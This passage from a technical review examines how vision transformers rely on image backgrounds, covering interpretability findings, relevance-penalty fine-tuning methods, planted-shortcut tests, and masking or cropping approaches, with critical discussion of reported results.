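The small version of DINOv2 is an expected exception, because it has no distinct group of high-norm tokens. The tokens called "high-norm" in this model are just the 2% with the largest norms, and every model has such a top 2%. The lack of a distinct group may also explain why Varma and colleagues, who used the same small model, linked high-norm tokens to background texture, although they studied an earlier layer.

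Fan and colleagues' removal test shows that the language model can work without the high-norm tokens. The test leaves open whether the vision transformer can, because the other tokens had already passed through all its layers and could have taken in information from the high-norm tokens before the removal. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons that create these tokens, the vision transformer lost accuracy.

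However, that loss doesn't prove that the network uses the tokens' information about the image. Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, and excess attention can go to a token with a fixed, harmless value. Jiang and colleagues report that the high norms can also take the form of a bias in the attention operation instead of a token. If the same bias works for every image, much of the role of these tokens is structural, which would partly support Fan and colleagues. There is strong evidence, at least in the models above, that high-norm tokens contain information about the whole image, but much weaker evidence that the final prediction depends on it.

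### Objects that the network finds and then loses

Bersch and colleagues looked inside a transformer as it failed to recognise objects on unrelated backgrounds. They took 75,000 composites from ImageNet-OOC1k and applied ViT-B/16's final classifier to every patch token as well as to the class token. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which label the network would give from each token alone.

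The transformer classified 57.2% of the composites correctly. It misclassified another 14.1% even though at least 20 of the 196 patch tokens indicated the object's class. Bersch and colleagues call these errors "found-but-lost". In the remaining 28.7%, which they call "no detection", fewer than 20 patch tokens indicated the right class. The table compares both kinds of error with "clean wins", the correct answers in which the object clearly dominated among the patches.

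| Outcome | Patches indicating the object's class, on average | Correct class in the class token's top five | Median rank of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean win | about 142 | 100% | 1 |
| Found-but-lost | about 54 | 98.7% | 2 |
| No detection | about 3.5 | 37% | 9 |

Found-but-lost errors are therefore usually near misses. They make up a third of all errors, but no-detection errors account for most of the drop in accuracy as the object and the scene become less related.

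In clean wins, 142 patches indicate the object, which is surprising because the object's bounding box covers only about a fifth of the image, or 40 patches. Most of the 142 must therefore lie in the background. This supports Shi and colleagues' claim that information about the object spreads to background tokens, but here it spreads to more patches when the network succeeds than when it fails. The spread may help the network to recognise the object, or the patch tokens may get the answer from the class token after the network has reached it.

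In found-but-lost cases, the patch tokens moved towards the object's class in the last layer while the class token moved away from it. On the distance scale used by Bersch and colleagues, the closeness of the class token's answer to the correct class fell from about 48% to 23%. They interpret this as a failure to combine the evidence in the patches. But some of the drop follows from how they selected the cases, because every found-but-lost image has a wrong final answer by definition, while the answer one layer earlier could still be right.

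The class token isn't essential to this kind of error. Bersch and colleagues also tested a transformer that averages its patch tokens, and 14.9% of its answers were found-but-lost. With averaging, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that 50 patches favour the object over the scene by 4 points each, and the other 146 favour the scene by 1.5. The average is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 - 146 \times 1.5}{196} \approx -0.1$$

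so the scene narrowly wins, although the patches that recognise the object do so with much more confidence.

To test whether the lost answers could be recovered, the researchers wrote a rule that replaces the network's first choice with its second when the two scores are close, the two classes are far apart on the distance scale, and the patches supporting the second choice form a tighter cluster in the next-to-last layer. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 correct answers wrong, raising overall accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

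Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds on the same 75,000 images, so this gain is probably overstated. With the same thresholds, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four other transformers. In the smallest, the rule spoiled more correct answers than it fixed found-but-lost errors, and the overall gain came from correcting errors of the other kind.

The composites also suit the rule unusually well. The correct label always belongs to a compact object pasted onto a larger scene, so preferring the more compact candidate is often right for that reason alone. The same preference would be wrong for a photograph labelled "seashore" that also contains a small boat. The recovery still shows that the network often has enough information to find the right answer, but, as Bersch and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish why the final prediction goes wrong. Editing the background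 tokens in the last layers and recording which errors disappear would be a more direct test.

### Switching off a misleading feature

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports an experiment that did change the network. The experiment used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a token's vector as the sum of a few features from a list of thousands. One feature might be active on green patches and another on animals' foreheads.

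They then traced which features contributed to a prediction. Starting in the last layer, they selected the features with the greatest estimated effect on the score of the predicted class. They then worked back to the first layer, selecting the features in each layer with the greatest estimated effect on those already chosen in the layer after it. Each estimate is a gradient multiplied by the difference between a feature's current activity and its median over many images. The result is a circuit, a small network of features that accounts for much of the prediction. In one image of a freight car, three features that responded to wheels, containers and graffiti fed into the "freight car" feature near the end of the network.

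The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues. For each class, they traced the circuit for a single image, picked out the feature that corresponded to the cue, and switched it off:

| Class | Feature switched off |
|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder |
| Freight car | Graffiti |
| Koala | Eucalyptus |
| Fireboat | Water jet |
| Hard disc | Label |
| Gondola | Houses and river |
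| Racket | Tennis court and player |

The test compared images that contain the object with images that contain only the cue, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Switching off one feature per class raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.904, which means that a cue-only image scored higher than an image of the real object in 9.6% of pairs instead of 14.6%. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917, so switching off a single feature per class achieved most of that improvement.

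Removing the feature changed how the network scored images with the cue alone, which is stronger evidence than finding the same feature in a map or with a probe. For hummingbirds, signs of a feeder had been raising the network's score for the bird. Not all seven cues are background shortcuts, because graffiti is on the freight car itself and the label is part of the hard disc.

Overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but the loss in the seven classes could be larger. They have 350 of the 50,000 validation images, and a drop of 0.1 points corresponds to 50 images. If all 50 were in the seven classes, one image in seven there would have gone from right to wrong. Measuring accuracy on each class, especially on photographs without the usual cue, would show whether this happened.

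The researchers also knew in advance which classes had misleading cues, and they identified the features by eye. Finding an unknown shortcut this way would be harder, because someone would have to recognise which feature in a circuit doesn't belong to the object.

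## Trials of fine-tuning that penalises reliance on the background

If a relevance map suggests that a classifier recognised a cow by the grass, one possible remedy is to fine-tune the classifier until the map shifts to the cow. Researchers do this by adding a loss term that penalises relevance assigned to the background. Training requires outlines of the objects, but the finished network needs only ordinary photographs. Unlike a hard mask, the penalty leaves the background patches in the image, so the network could still use them.

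### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced an early form of this penalty in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". Their method combines ordinary cross-entropy with a penalty on input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Chefer and colleagues write the penalty for an image x as

$$L_{bg} = \left(\frac{\partial \sum_k \log p_k}{\partial x}\cdot \bar S\right)^2$$

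Here p_k is the probability of class k, and S̄ is 1 for background pixels and 0 for the object's pixels. The penalty is zero if slight changes to the background would not change the sum of the log-probabilities. GradMask (2019) is similar but uses only the gradient of the correct class's score.

Both methods penalise the network throughout training, which takes a lot of computation for a large transformer. In 2022, Chefer and colleagues instead fine-tuned already trained networks on a small number of images, and replaced input gradients with their own relevance maps.

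### The three terms of the loss

Each training image comes with a mask S that is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, and S̄ is the reverse. R is the relevance map, with values from 0 to 1. The loss contains a background term, a foreground term and a confidence term:

$$L_{bg} = \mathrm{MSE}(R\odot\bar S,\,0), \qquad L_{fg} = \mathrm{MSE}(R\odot S,\,1)$$

$$L_{conf} = \mathrm{CE}\big(M(x),\,\arg\max M(x)\big)$$

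$$L = 0.8\,(2L_{bg} + 0.3L_{fg}) + 0.2L_{conf}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, CE is cross-entropy, and M(x) is the network's output. The background term lowers relevance outside the object, and the foreground term raises it inside. Chefer and colleagues gave the foreground term a small weight because they considered background relevance the more common problem. They also wanted to let the network concentrate on particular features of the object, which a uniform target of 1 would discourage.

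The confidence term increases the probability of whatever class the network already predicts. If the network classifies a cow as a horse, the term raises the probability of "horse". It is meant to keep the network's predictions close to the original ones, because fine-tuning on the map alone produced maps that resembled the object's outline while accuracy collapsed. Since the term uses the predicted class, none of the three terms needs the correct label.

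Suppose a map has four patches, two showing a cow and two showing grass. The cow patches have relevance 0.2 and 0.6, the grass patches have 0.9 and 0.3, and the network predicts "cow" with a probability of 0.7. Then

$$L_{bg} = \frac{0.9^2+0.3^2}{4} = 0.225, \qquad L_{fg} = \frac{(1-0.2)^2+(1-0.6)^2}{4} = 0.200$$

$$L = 0.8\,(2\times0.225 + 0.3\times0.200) + 0.2\times(-\ln 0.7) \approx 0.479$$

(Taken literally, the foreground formula also compares the zeros at the two grass positions with 1. This adds a constant that has no effect on training, so the calculation omits it.)

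Lowering the relevance of the stronger grass patch reduces the loss at a rate of 0.72 per unit, while raising the relevance of the weaker cow patch reduces it at a rate of only about 0.10. Training therefore mostly lowers the relevance of the background. If relevance falls to 0.3 and 0.1 on the grass patches and rises to 0.5 and 0.9 on the cow patches, and the probability of "cow" rises to 0.8, the loss drops to about 0.10. This calculation does not include what the network would predict if the grass were replaced with sand.

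### How much data it takes

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned models for 50 epochs on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and used another 414 images for validation. The masks came either from people or from TokenCut, which finds the main object using a vision transformer trained without labels. In their tests on ViT-B, using more than three images per class did not improve robustness further, and two worked nearly as well as three.

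The learning rate was the only setting that varied between models. As a rule of thumb, the researchers chose the highest rate that didn't lower validation accuracy by more than 2 to 3%, so they deliberately accepted a small drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

### Results on original and shifted images

The experiments covered seven models from three families: the standard vision transformer, AugReg (the same design with a different training recipe) and DeiT. The table shows results with human-made masks for the Base version of the standard transformer, and the average across all seven models.

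| Test images | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Average change, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 81.5% | 80.3% | −0.8 points |
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs, similar to ImageNet) | 71.1% | 70.0% | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs on which standard models fail) | 16.0% | 24.1% | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | 35.1% | 42.2% | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and sculptures) | 33.8% | 36.3% | +2.7 |
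| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4% | 36.2% | +0.9 |
| SI-Score, rotated objects (synthetic) | 39.1% | 46.2% | +5.2 |

Automatic masks worked about as well, with average gains of 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet and a loss of 0.5 on the validation set. The gains persisted when Chefer and colleagues repeated the experiment with three different selections of classes. For ViT-B on ImageNet-A, accuracy averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

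Chefer and colleagues suggest that accuracy on art and sketches improved less because these images often have plain backgrounds or none. This is plausible, and differences in accuracy before fine-tuning don't fully explain the pattern. For ViT-B, errors fell by about 10% on ImageNet-A and 11% on ObjectNet, but by only 4% on ImageNet-R and 1% on sketches. But none of these test sets changes only the background, so the gains may also have other causes.

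The older penalties achieved less. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B reached 18.9% with the penalty from Ross and colleagues and 17.5% with GradMask, though neither reduced the model's accuracy on the original images. Chefer and colleagues had to adapt both methods to fine-tuning and found them hard to tune, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would work if applied throughout training.

### Which terms matter

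Chefer and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with parts of the loss removed or changed. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, in that order.

| Version | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5 / 16.0 / 35.1 | 80.8 / 12.9 / 31.4 |
| Full loss | 80.3 / 24.1 / 42.2 | 80.5 / 17.2 / 35.9 |
| Without the background term | 81.5 / 19.1 / 39.7 | 81.0 / 13.2 / 33.0 |
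| Without the foreground term | 80.2 / 24.1 / 41.8 | 80.3 / 17.9 / 35.8 |
| Without the confidence term | 77.8 / 17.9 / 37.6 | 81.0 / 15.5 / 36.1 |
| Correct label in place of the predicted one | 81.7 / 21.5 / 40.3 | 80.7 / 17.2 / 35.6 |
| Background term only | 66.0 / 18.0 / 32.1 | 71.7 / 13.1 / 29.2 |
| Foreground term only | 77.1 / 8.9 / 31.4 | 79.8 / 6.9 / 28.3 |

The background term causes most of the improvement on ImageNet-A and also the loss of accuracy on the original images. Without it, ViT-B gains 3.1 points on ImageNet-A instead of 8.1, and DeiT-B gains 0.3 instead of 4.3. On ObjectNet, ViT-B still gains 4.6 points instead of 7.1, so something else in the procedure must also help there. The ablations don't include a run with the confidence term alone, which would show how much of the gain comes from further training on the network's own predictions.

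The background term performs badly on its own because a network can satisfy it by making the whole map zero, including the object. A map of ones everywhere would satisfy the foreground term.

### Where the penalty helps and where it hurts

The gains extended to the 500 classes that the researchers left out of fine-tuning. Across the three Base models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 6.4 points for the classes used in fine-tuning and by 6.7 points for the others. Accuracy on the ordinary validation images didn't change for the classes used in fine-tuning but fell by 1.9 points for the rest.

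Some classes did much worse after fine-tuning. Chefer and colleagues found that fine-tuning often helped classes with small objects considerably, but tended to harm classes whose objects sit in the background or depend on context. "Pool table" was one of the two classes harmed most on ImageNet-A. Its photographs often show something else in front of the table, and the fine-tuned network named that object instead. A network that learns to prefer prominent objects can mistake the one closest to the camera for the labelled object.

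The maps improved in all seven models. For ViT-B, the overlap between the map and the object's outline (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) rose from 58.3% to 65.8%. But models whose maps improved more didn't reliably gain more accuracy. The large AugReg model's overlap rose by 17.4 points and its ObjectNet accuracy by 5.1, while ViT-B's rose by 7.5 and 7.1.

### Concepts instead of whole objects

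Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, argue that the outline of a whole object is too coarse a guide. To recognise a bird, for example, they want a network to use features such as the wings and the long beak. They therefore replace the object mask with a mask of such features, which they call concepts, and create it without hand labelling:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, lists features that distinguish each class.
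2. The researchers run GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, on 30 images per class. They keep the features it finds in at least 15% of them.
3. For each training image, they combine the outlines of all the remaining features into one mask.

This produced 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, just under four per class. The researchers also required the concepts to overlap sufficiently with the object, but every concept that passed the 15% test met this condition.

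The loss keeps the confidence term and uses logarithms in place of squared errors:

$$L_{align} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log R_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in \bar S}\log(1-R_p)$$

S is now the set of positions showing a concept, S̄ contains all other positions, and R comes from AttnLRP, an attribution method that distributes the class score backwards through the layers. In the four-patch example, suppose that only the cow patch with relevance 0.6 shows a listed feature, such as the head. The cow's other patch then counts as non-concept, like the grass, and the loss is

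$$0.5\times0.51 + 1.2\times\frac{0.22+2.30+0.36}{3} \approx 1.41$$

The grass patch with relevance 0.9 contributes 2.30 of the 2.88 in the numerator, so the logarithm penalises a strong background response especially heavily.

A concept mask can also include parts of the background. Elisha and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a branch can help identify a lorikeet and water can help identify a duck. But if "water" is one of the concepts for ducks, the loss rewards relevance on the water, which is the shortcut that Waterbirds tests for. Their method therefore penalises relevance on whatever the concept list leaves out, which is not always the same as the background.

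### Gains over whole-object masks

Elisha and colleagues used as much data as Chefer and colleagues, three images from each of 500 classes, and ran the older method on the same models. The table compares the two methods on the ImageNet validation set and on the rotated objects of SI-Score. The older method's results are for the version that uses human-made masks.

| Model | ImageNet: original | Object masks | Concept masks | Rotated: original | Object masks | Concept masks |
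|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.4% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 40.3% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| DINOv2 | 81.1% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 41.1% | 49.6% | 51.9% |
| DeiT-III | 82.2% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 42.0% | 49.7% | 51.6% |

Concept masks avoided the small loss on ordinary images. They beat the older method by 0.1 to 2.3 points on the three parts of SI-Score, which vary the object's position, rotation and size. The older method had already gained 3.6 to 11.4 points over the original networks, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the concepts.

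This comparison also changes the loss and the attribution method. Elisha and colleagues ran another test in which they kept their own loss and changed only the masks. ViT-B scored 26.1% on ImageNet-A with concept masks and 24.1% with object outlines. On ObjectNet, it scored 42.3% with concept masks and 41.7% with object outlines. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 16.1% on ImageNet-A and 35.1% on ObjectNet.

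*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports different results for what appears to be the same model, so the size of its gains on several test sets is uncertain. After fine-tuning, ViT-B scores 54.3% on ObjectNet and 48.5% on ImageNet-R in the main results, but 42.3% and 36.7% in the comparison of masks. The project page puts the original accuracy on ImageNet-R at 30.3%, which makes the gain in the main results 18.2 points, compared with 2.9 points in the comparison of masks.

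On six of nine test sets, the ablation results for ViT-B are within 0.1 points of the figures that Chefer and colleagues published for their own method in 2022, including 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 46.2% on rotated objects. Two methods with different masks, attribution maps and losses would rarely produce such similar results. An independent replication would make the case for concept masks much stronger.

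### A test with planted shortcuts

All these trials measured accuracy on difficult images and examined how the maps looked, but didn't control which shortcut the network had learned. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves so they could measure how much the network used them.

They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures in ten classes, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Each item had a random size, angle and position. The network had to name the item, and one of three cues predicted the answer:

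- a coloured square in the top left corner
- the class of the background photograph, so that one kind of clothing might usually appear on ships
- a colour cast over the whole image, including the clothing

The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same proportion of matches, and another had randomly assigned cues, which matched the label 10% of the time. The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet.

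Researchers compared four additions to the usual loss. Two constrain the attribution map, which here consists of input gradients, as in the 2017 method. "Invariance" penalises attribution outside the object, and "alignment" rewards a map that matches the object's mask. The other two change the training images. "Sufficiency" also trains the network on images that show only the object against a uniform colour, and "uncertainty" trains it to give every class the same probability when a disc hides the object.

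To measure shortcut use, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on the object alone and on the cue alone, then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{cue only}}$$

Φ is a network's accuracy on objects minus its accuracy on cues. If a network scores 40% on objects and 90% on cues, Φ is −50 points. If training changes these scores to 60% and 50%, Φ rises to +10. The two accuracies need to be checked separately, because Φ also rises when both fall but accuracy on cues falls more. Uncertainty training often lowered both accuracies.

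### Did better maps go with less shortcut use?

Larger improvements in the attribution maps mostly didn't bring larger gains in accuracy. The map penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average while improving the maps less. These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose its strength by its accuracy on the test set with random cues.

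When the cue was a coloured square, the ordinary ResNet18 depended on it more than on the clothing at all three levels of correlation. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift towards the clothing and some of the clearest gains in accuracy. Invariance and alignment moved the maps onto the object more strongly, but had smaller and less consistent effects on what the network used.

The results for backgrounds were similar when the correlation was high. At lower correlations, the network already relied mainly on the clothing, so there was less to correct. Sufficiency worked well for both squares and backgrounds because showing the object alone removes them completely.

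The colour cast was the hardest case because it changes the clothing as well as the background, so cutting out the object doesn't remove it. Sufficiency helped less here, and less reliably. The map penalties were more competitive, but their gains were small and inconsistent. Maps of this shortcut are also hard to interpret, because a network could rely only on the clothing and still use its tint to predict the label, and its map would then match the object's mask perfectly.

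The improvement in the maps depended more on the type of penalty than on the type of shortcut. Gradient-based maps, like those used in training, improved most. Maps made by covering parts of the image and recording the effect on the output improved less, and less consistently. This suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the kind of map used in training.

Dembinsky and colleagues also ran deletion tests to see how well the maps predicted the networks' behaviour. In one case, where a square matched the label 95% of the time, they applied all four additions to ResNet18 together. Accuracy with random cues rose, the network relied more on the clothing, and the maps moved onto it, but the maps did worse in the deletion test. The researchers attribute this to the maps having moved further towards the object than the network's behaviour had. Before the intervention, a map that highlighted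 the square could be very accurate because the network was using it.

The vision transformer started from better results and had less room to improve, but the overall conclusions were the same. However, its deletion scores improved more often, particularly for methods that had scored poorly at first.

### How a network can satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour

Dembinsky and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A simple calculation shows how this can happen with gradients. Let b be 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and suppose the background adds 3 tanh(kb) to the score for "cow". The tanh function rises steeply near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1, and a larger k makes the rise steeper.

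| k | Gradient on grass | Change in score when sand replaces grass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | −4.57 |
| 5 | 0.003 | −6.00 |

Increasing k from 1 to 5 almost eliminates the gradient, and therefore the penalty, but makes the network depend even more on the background. The penalty measures only the effect of slight changes to the grass, whereas the network fails when sand replaces the grass. Relevance maps have the same weakness because they also use gradients.

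Relevance maps discard negative values, so they leave out evidence against the chosen class. If sand lowers the score for "cow", a map for "cow" may show no relevance on the sand. The loss term for background relevance then has nothing to penalise there, even though the sand can make the classifier miss a cow on a beach.

### What supporters of the method can answer

The improved accuracy is the best evidence that fine-tuning changed more than the appearance of the maps. Better-looking maps would not by themselves explain why the networks recognised more objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, including objects from classes they hadn't seen during fine-tuning. The ablations also link much of the gain to the background term. Chefer and colleagues report deletion tests in which the maps still reflected the networks' decisions after fine-tuning.

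Two other differences between the sets of experiments could matter. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised input gradients, which may suit transformers less well than relevance maps do. Their ordinary cross-entropy loss also kept rewarding use of the planted cue throughout training, whereas the confidence term in the other experiments only reinforces the network's existing answers. They don't reject map penalties altogether, and cite work on detecting cracks in materials, where a target map based on the physical stress around the crack can be useful.

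These replies make it likely that fine-tuning changes how the networks classify images, but they don't show whether the networks depend less on the background. The gains might partly come from using more of the object or from sharper predictions, either of which would also help on difficult photographs. This is a serious possibility because ViT-B kept most of its ObjectNet gain when fine-tuned without the background term.

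### The control that would settle it

The decisive test is to replace the backgrounds in images and compare the network's predictions before and after fine-tuning. ImageNet-9 already includes suitable images. If the penalty reduces reliance on the background, the gap in accuracy between objects on backgrounds from their own class and objects on random backgrounds should narrow. Accuracy on the matching backgrounds should not fall, because a drop there could also narrow the gap.

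Researchers could test whether the masks cause the change by fine-tuning two more copies of the same network for the same number of steps, one with only the confidence term and the other with masks taken from different photographs. Masks from other photographs still tend to cover the middle of the picture, where many objects are, so that copy would show how much of the gain comes from a general preference for the centre. If the copy trained with the correct masks changes its answers less often than both of the others when the background changes, the penalty has worked as intended.

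## Trials of masks and altered attention

A hard mask keeps background patches from reaching the prediction at all, whereas a penalty on relevance does not. Researchers have also tried crops, which work similarly, and gentler changes that only discourage the network from mixing object and background. Stricter methods depend more on finding the object correctly and remove more useful context.

### Masking patches before they mix

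*Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (Miketek, Barchielli and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard mask in a vision transformer that classifies fragments of paintings by artistic style. The fragments have irregular shapes, so many patches of the square image show only the blank area around them. The mask sets l_i = 1 if patch i contains any part of the fragment, and l_i = 0 otherwise. Patches i and j can exchange information only if l_i l_j = 1, meaning that both contain part of the fragment. The class token can also draw information only from patches that contain part of the fragment.

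A network can enforce this rule by adding a matrix M to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l_i l_j = 1\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, a forbidden pair gets no weight. In the earlier example of 40 object patches and 156 background patches, only 40 × 40 = 1,600 of the 38,416 pairs of patches remain. The background still received 59% of the class token's attention to patches when the object's scores were higher by 1, and the mask reduces this share to zero.

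The rule keeps a whole patch if even one of its pixels belongs to the object. This matters mainly for small objects. A 10-by-10-pixel object inside a single patch covers 100 of its 256 pixels, so 61% of the network's input is still background. If the object lies across the corner where four patches meet, the background share rises to 90%.

The mask raised accuracy on the fragments from 60.4% to 61.6%, but this difference could be due to chance because Miketek and colleagues trained each network only once and the test fragments came from just eight artworks. The share of attribution on the background didn't fall (9.6% without the mask, 10.6% with it). Pixels in fully masked patches can't affect the prediction, so this share probably belongs to background pixels in the mixed patches, or reflects imprecision in the attribution method. The experiment also doesn't test whether masking prevents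 a background shortcut, because the background was blank rather than a scene that usually accompanies one of the styles.

### Why a late mask leaks

Some networks apply the mask only to the final tokens, when the object's tokens already contain background information. For example, if an object patch in the first layer places 59% of its attention on the background, the layer adds a mixture of mostly background content to the object's token. Deleting the background tokens afterwards doesn't remove that content, and later layers may have added more. A soft mask also lets background information through, because it gives the background small weights instead of zero.

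*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compares early and late masks on Waterbird200. This test set takes photographs from CUB, which covers 200 bird species, and replaces their backgrounds with mismatched ones. In the table, a segmentation network trained on bird outlines supplied both the early and late masks. The unmasked networks use DINOv2.

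| Network | Original photographs | Mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, only the classifier trained | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| No mask, whole network fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Late mask | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Early mask | 91.4% | 88.8% |

The late mask lowers accuracy only slightly on the original photographs, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal the leak. On mismatched backgrounds, the network with the late mask does slightly worse than an unmasked network whose pre-trained weights stayed fixed. With the early mask, accuracy falls by only 2.6 points when the background changes. The pattern is the same on the two-class Waterbirds test, where worst-group accuracy with correct outlines was 97.2% for an early mask and 84.0% for a late one.

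### Letting one network choose what the next one sees

In practice, a classifier rarely receives an outline of the object. Aniraj and colleagues therefore built a network, iFAM, that makes its own mask in two stages:

1. A vision transformer processes the whole image and assigns each patch to the background or to one of K object parts, such as a bird's head or wing.
2. The network merges the parts into a single mask of ones and zeros. A second vision transformer then classifies the image with every background patch masked in every layer.

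The first stage receives the whole image because the surroundings help to locate the object. Training needs no annotations beyond image labels, and loss terms encourage coherent parts with the same meaning across images. Rounding the mask to ones and zeros would normally stop gradients from passing back to the first stage. Training therefore uses the rounded mask to make the prediction but the unrounded values to compute the gradients, so that errors in the second stage can improve the selection in the first.

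On Waterbird200, the two-stage network with four parts reached 86.1%, close to the accuracy of the early mask that relied on outlines. On two-class Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 97.0%, slightly above the 95.8% of a fine-tuned DINOv2 without a mask. The gain was larger on a MetaShift task with cats and dogs, where worst-group accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.6%. The training images in that task show dogs mostly outdoors, while the test images show both animals indoors.

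ImageNet-9 provides the background test that the studies of relevance penalties lacked. A network that hides the context reached 91.1% accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 87.1% for a DINOv2 network of the same size. On matching backgrounds it reached 93.5%, compared with 93.1%, so the gap between matching and random backgrounds was 2.4 points instead of 6.0. Its accuracy on the original photographs was slightly lower, at 97.5% compared with 98.1%.

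Aniraj and colleagues also removed parts of the design to find out which mattered. The table gives accuracy on Waterbird200 and worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs.

| Version | Waterbird200 | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network, four parts | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks in the second stage | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second stage (a late, soft mask) | 76.0% | 75.5% |

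Masking early matters much more than making the mask strictly binary. Removing the second stage also removes a fully fine-tuned transformer, but losing that transformer is unlikely to explain the drop on Waterbird200, because fine-tuning an unmasked network made it less robust there.

### When the selection is wrong

The mask only stops the second stage from seeing the excluded patches. The first stage still sees the background, which can affect which patches it selects. If it selected whole birds on land but only heads on water, the second stage could infer the background from the mask's shape. Aniraj and colleagues point out that earlier selectors could encode the class in this way. The part-shaping losses are meant to prevent such patterns, and the much lower accuracy without them suggests they help.

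A more visible error is selecting scenery or other objects as part of the foreground. With two parts, the MetaShift network assigned one to the animals and the other to things that often appeared with them. With eight parts, one covered indoor furnishings, and worst-group accuracy was only 78.8%. Because each part has roughly the same meaning in every image, a user can look at a few examples and switch off the part that doesn't belong. Doing so raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%. Also discarding patches that weren't similar enough to their assigned part raised it to 83.0%, still below the 88.6% reached with four parts.

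Removing a part is harder when the shortcut lies on the organ the classifier needs to examine. In chest X-rays, a drainage tube often means the patient has already been treated for a collapsed lung. The two-stage network reached a worst-group AUROC of 65.9% for this diagnosis, compared with 48.1% with a late mask. One of its parts covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear. Dropping that part raised the worst-group AUROC to 67.3% but lowered the average from 92.1% to 90.6%.

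### Choosing crops with a smaller network

*A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) hides the background by cropping. A small vision transformer selects the crops, and a much larger one encodes them. Both are pretrained without labels, and only a simple classifier on top needs training for the task.

The small transformer processes the image at 224 by 224 pixels. The method averages the class token's last-layer attention over the heads, then finds the 64-by-64 square that contains the most attention and the best 32-by-32 square that doesn't overlap it. After enlarging both crops to 224 by 224 pixels, it passes them to the large transformer T separately. A logistic regression classifier f combines the results:

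$$\hat y = f\big([T(c_1),\,T(c_2)]\big)$$

The two crops, c₁ and c₂, cover about 10% of the image. Nothing outside them reaches the large transformer, although a square crop usually includes some background around the object.

Attention doesn't reliably show what a network used, but this method uses it only to find the object. Rammohan and colleagues checked how well it does this by measuring the share of the class token's attention to patches that fell inside annotated boxes. Smaller self-supervised transformers usually located objects better than larger ones. On Waterbirds, the share fell from 82.0% in the smallest DINOv2 model (21 million parameters) to 60.8% in the largest (1.1 billion). In DINOv3, it fell from 76.7% to 57.7% as the network grew from 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The boxes were the same for every network, so differences in chance level can't explain the decline.

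Small size alone does not make a transformer focus on the bird. A small transformer trained on labels put only 39.4% of its attention inside the Waterbirds bounding boxes, compared with 68.9% for a DINO transformer of the same design trained on the same images. CLIP-style networks showed no consistent relationship between size and localisation.

The decline seems to occur late in the larger networks. In the largest DINOv2 model, the class token's attention to registers rises from 41% in layer 32 to 55% in layer 40, the last. Over the same layers, the share of patch attention inside the box drops by 13 points. The problem is worse without registers, and the attention of large networks then peaks outside the box in more than 80% of images. This fits the earlier finding that high-norm tokens often occur in the background and attract attention. Taking the map from an earlier layer improved the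 final results in 40 of 60 cases where the best layer wasn't the last.

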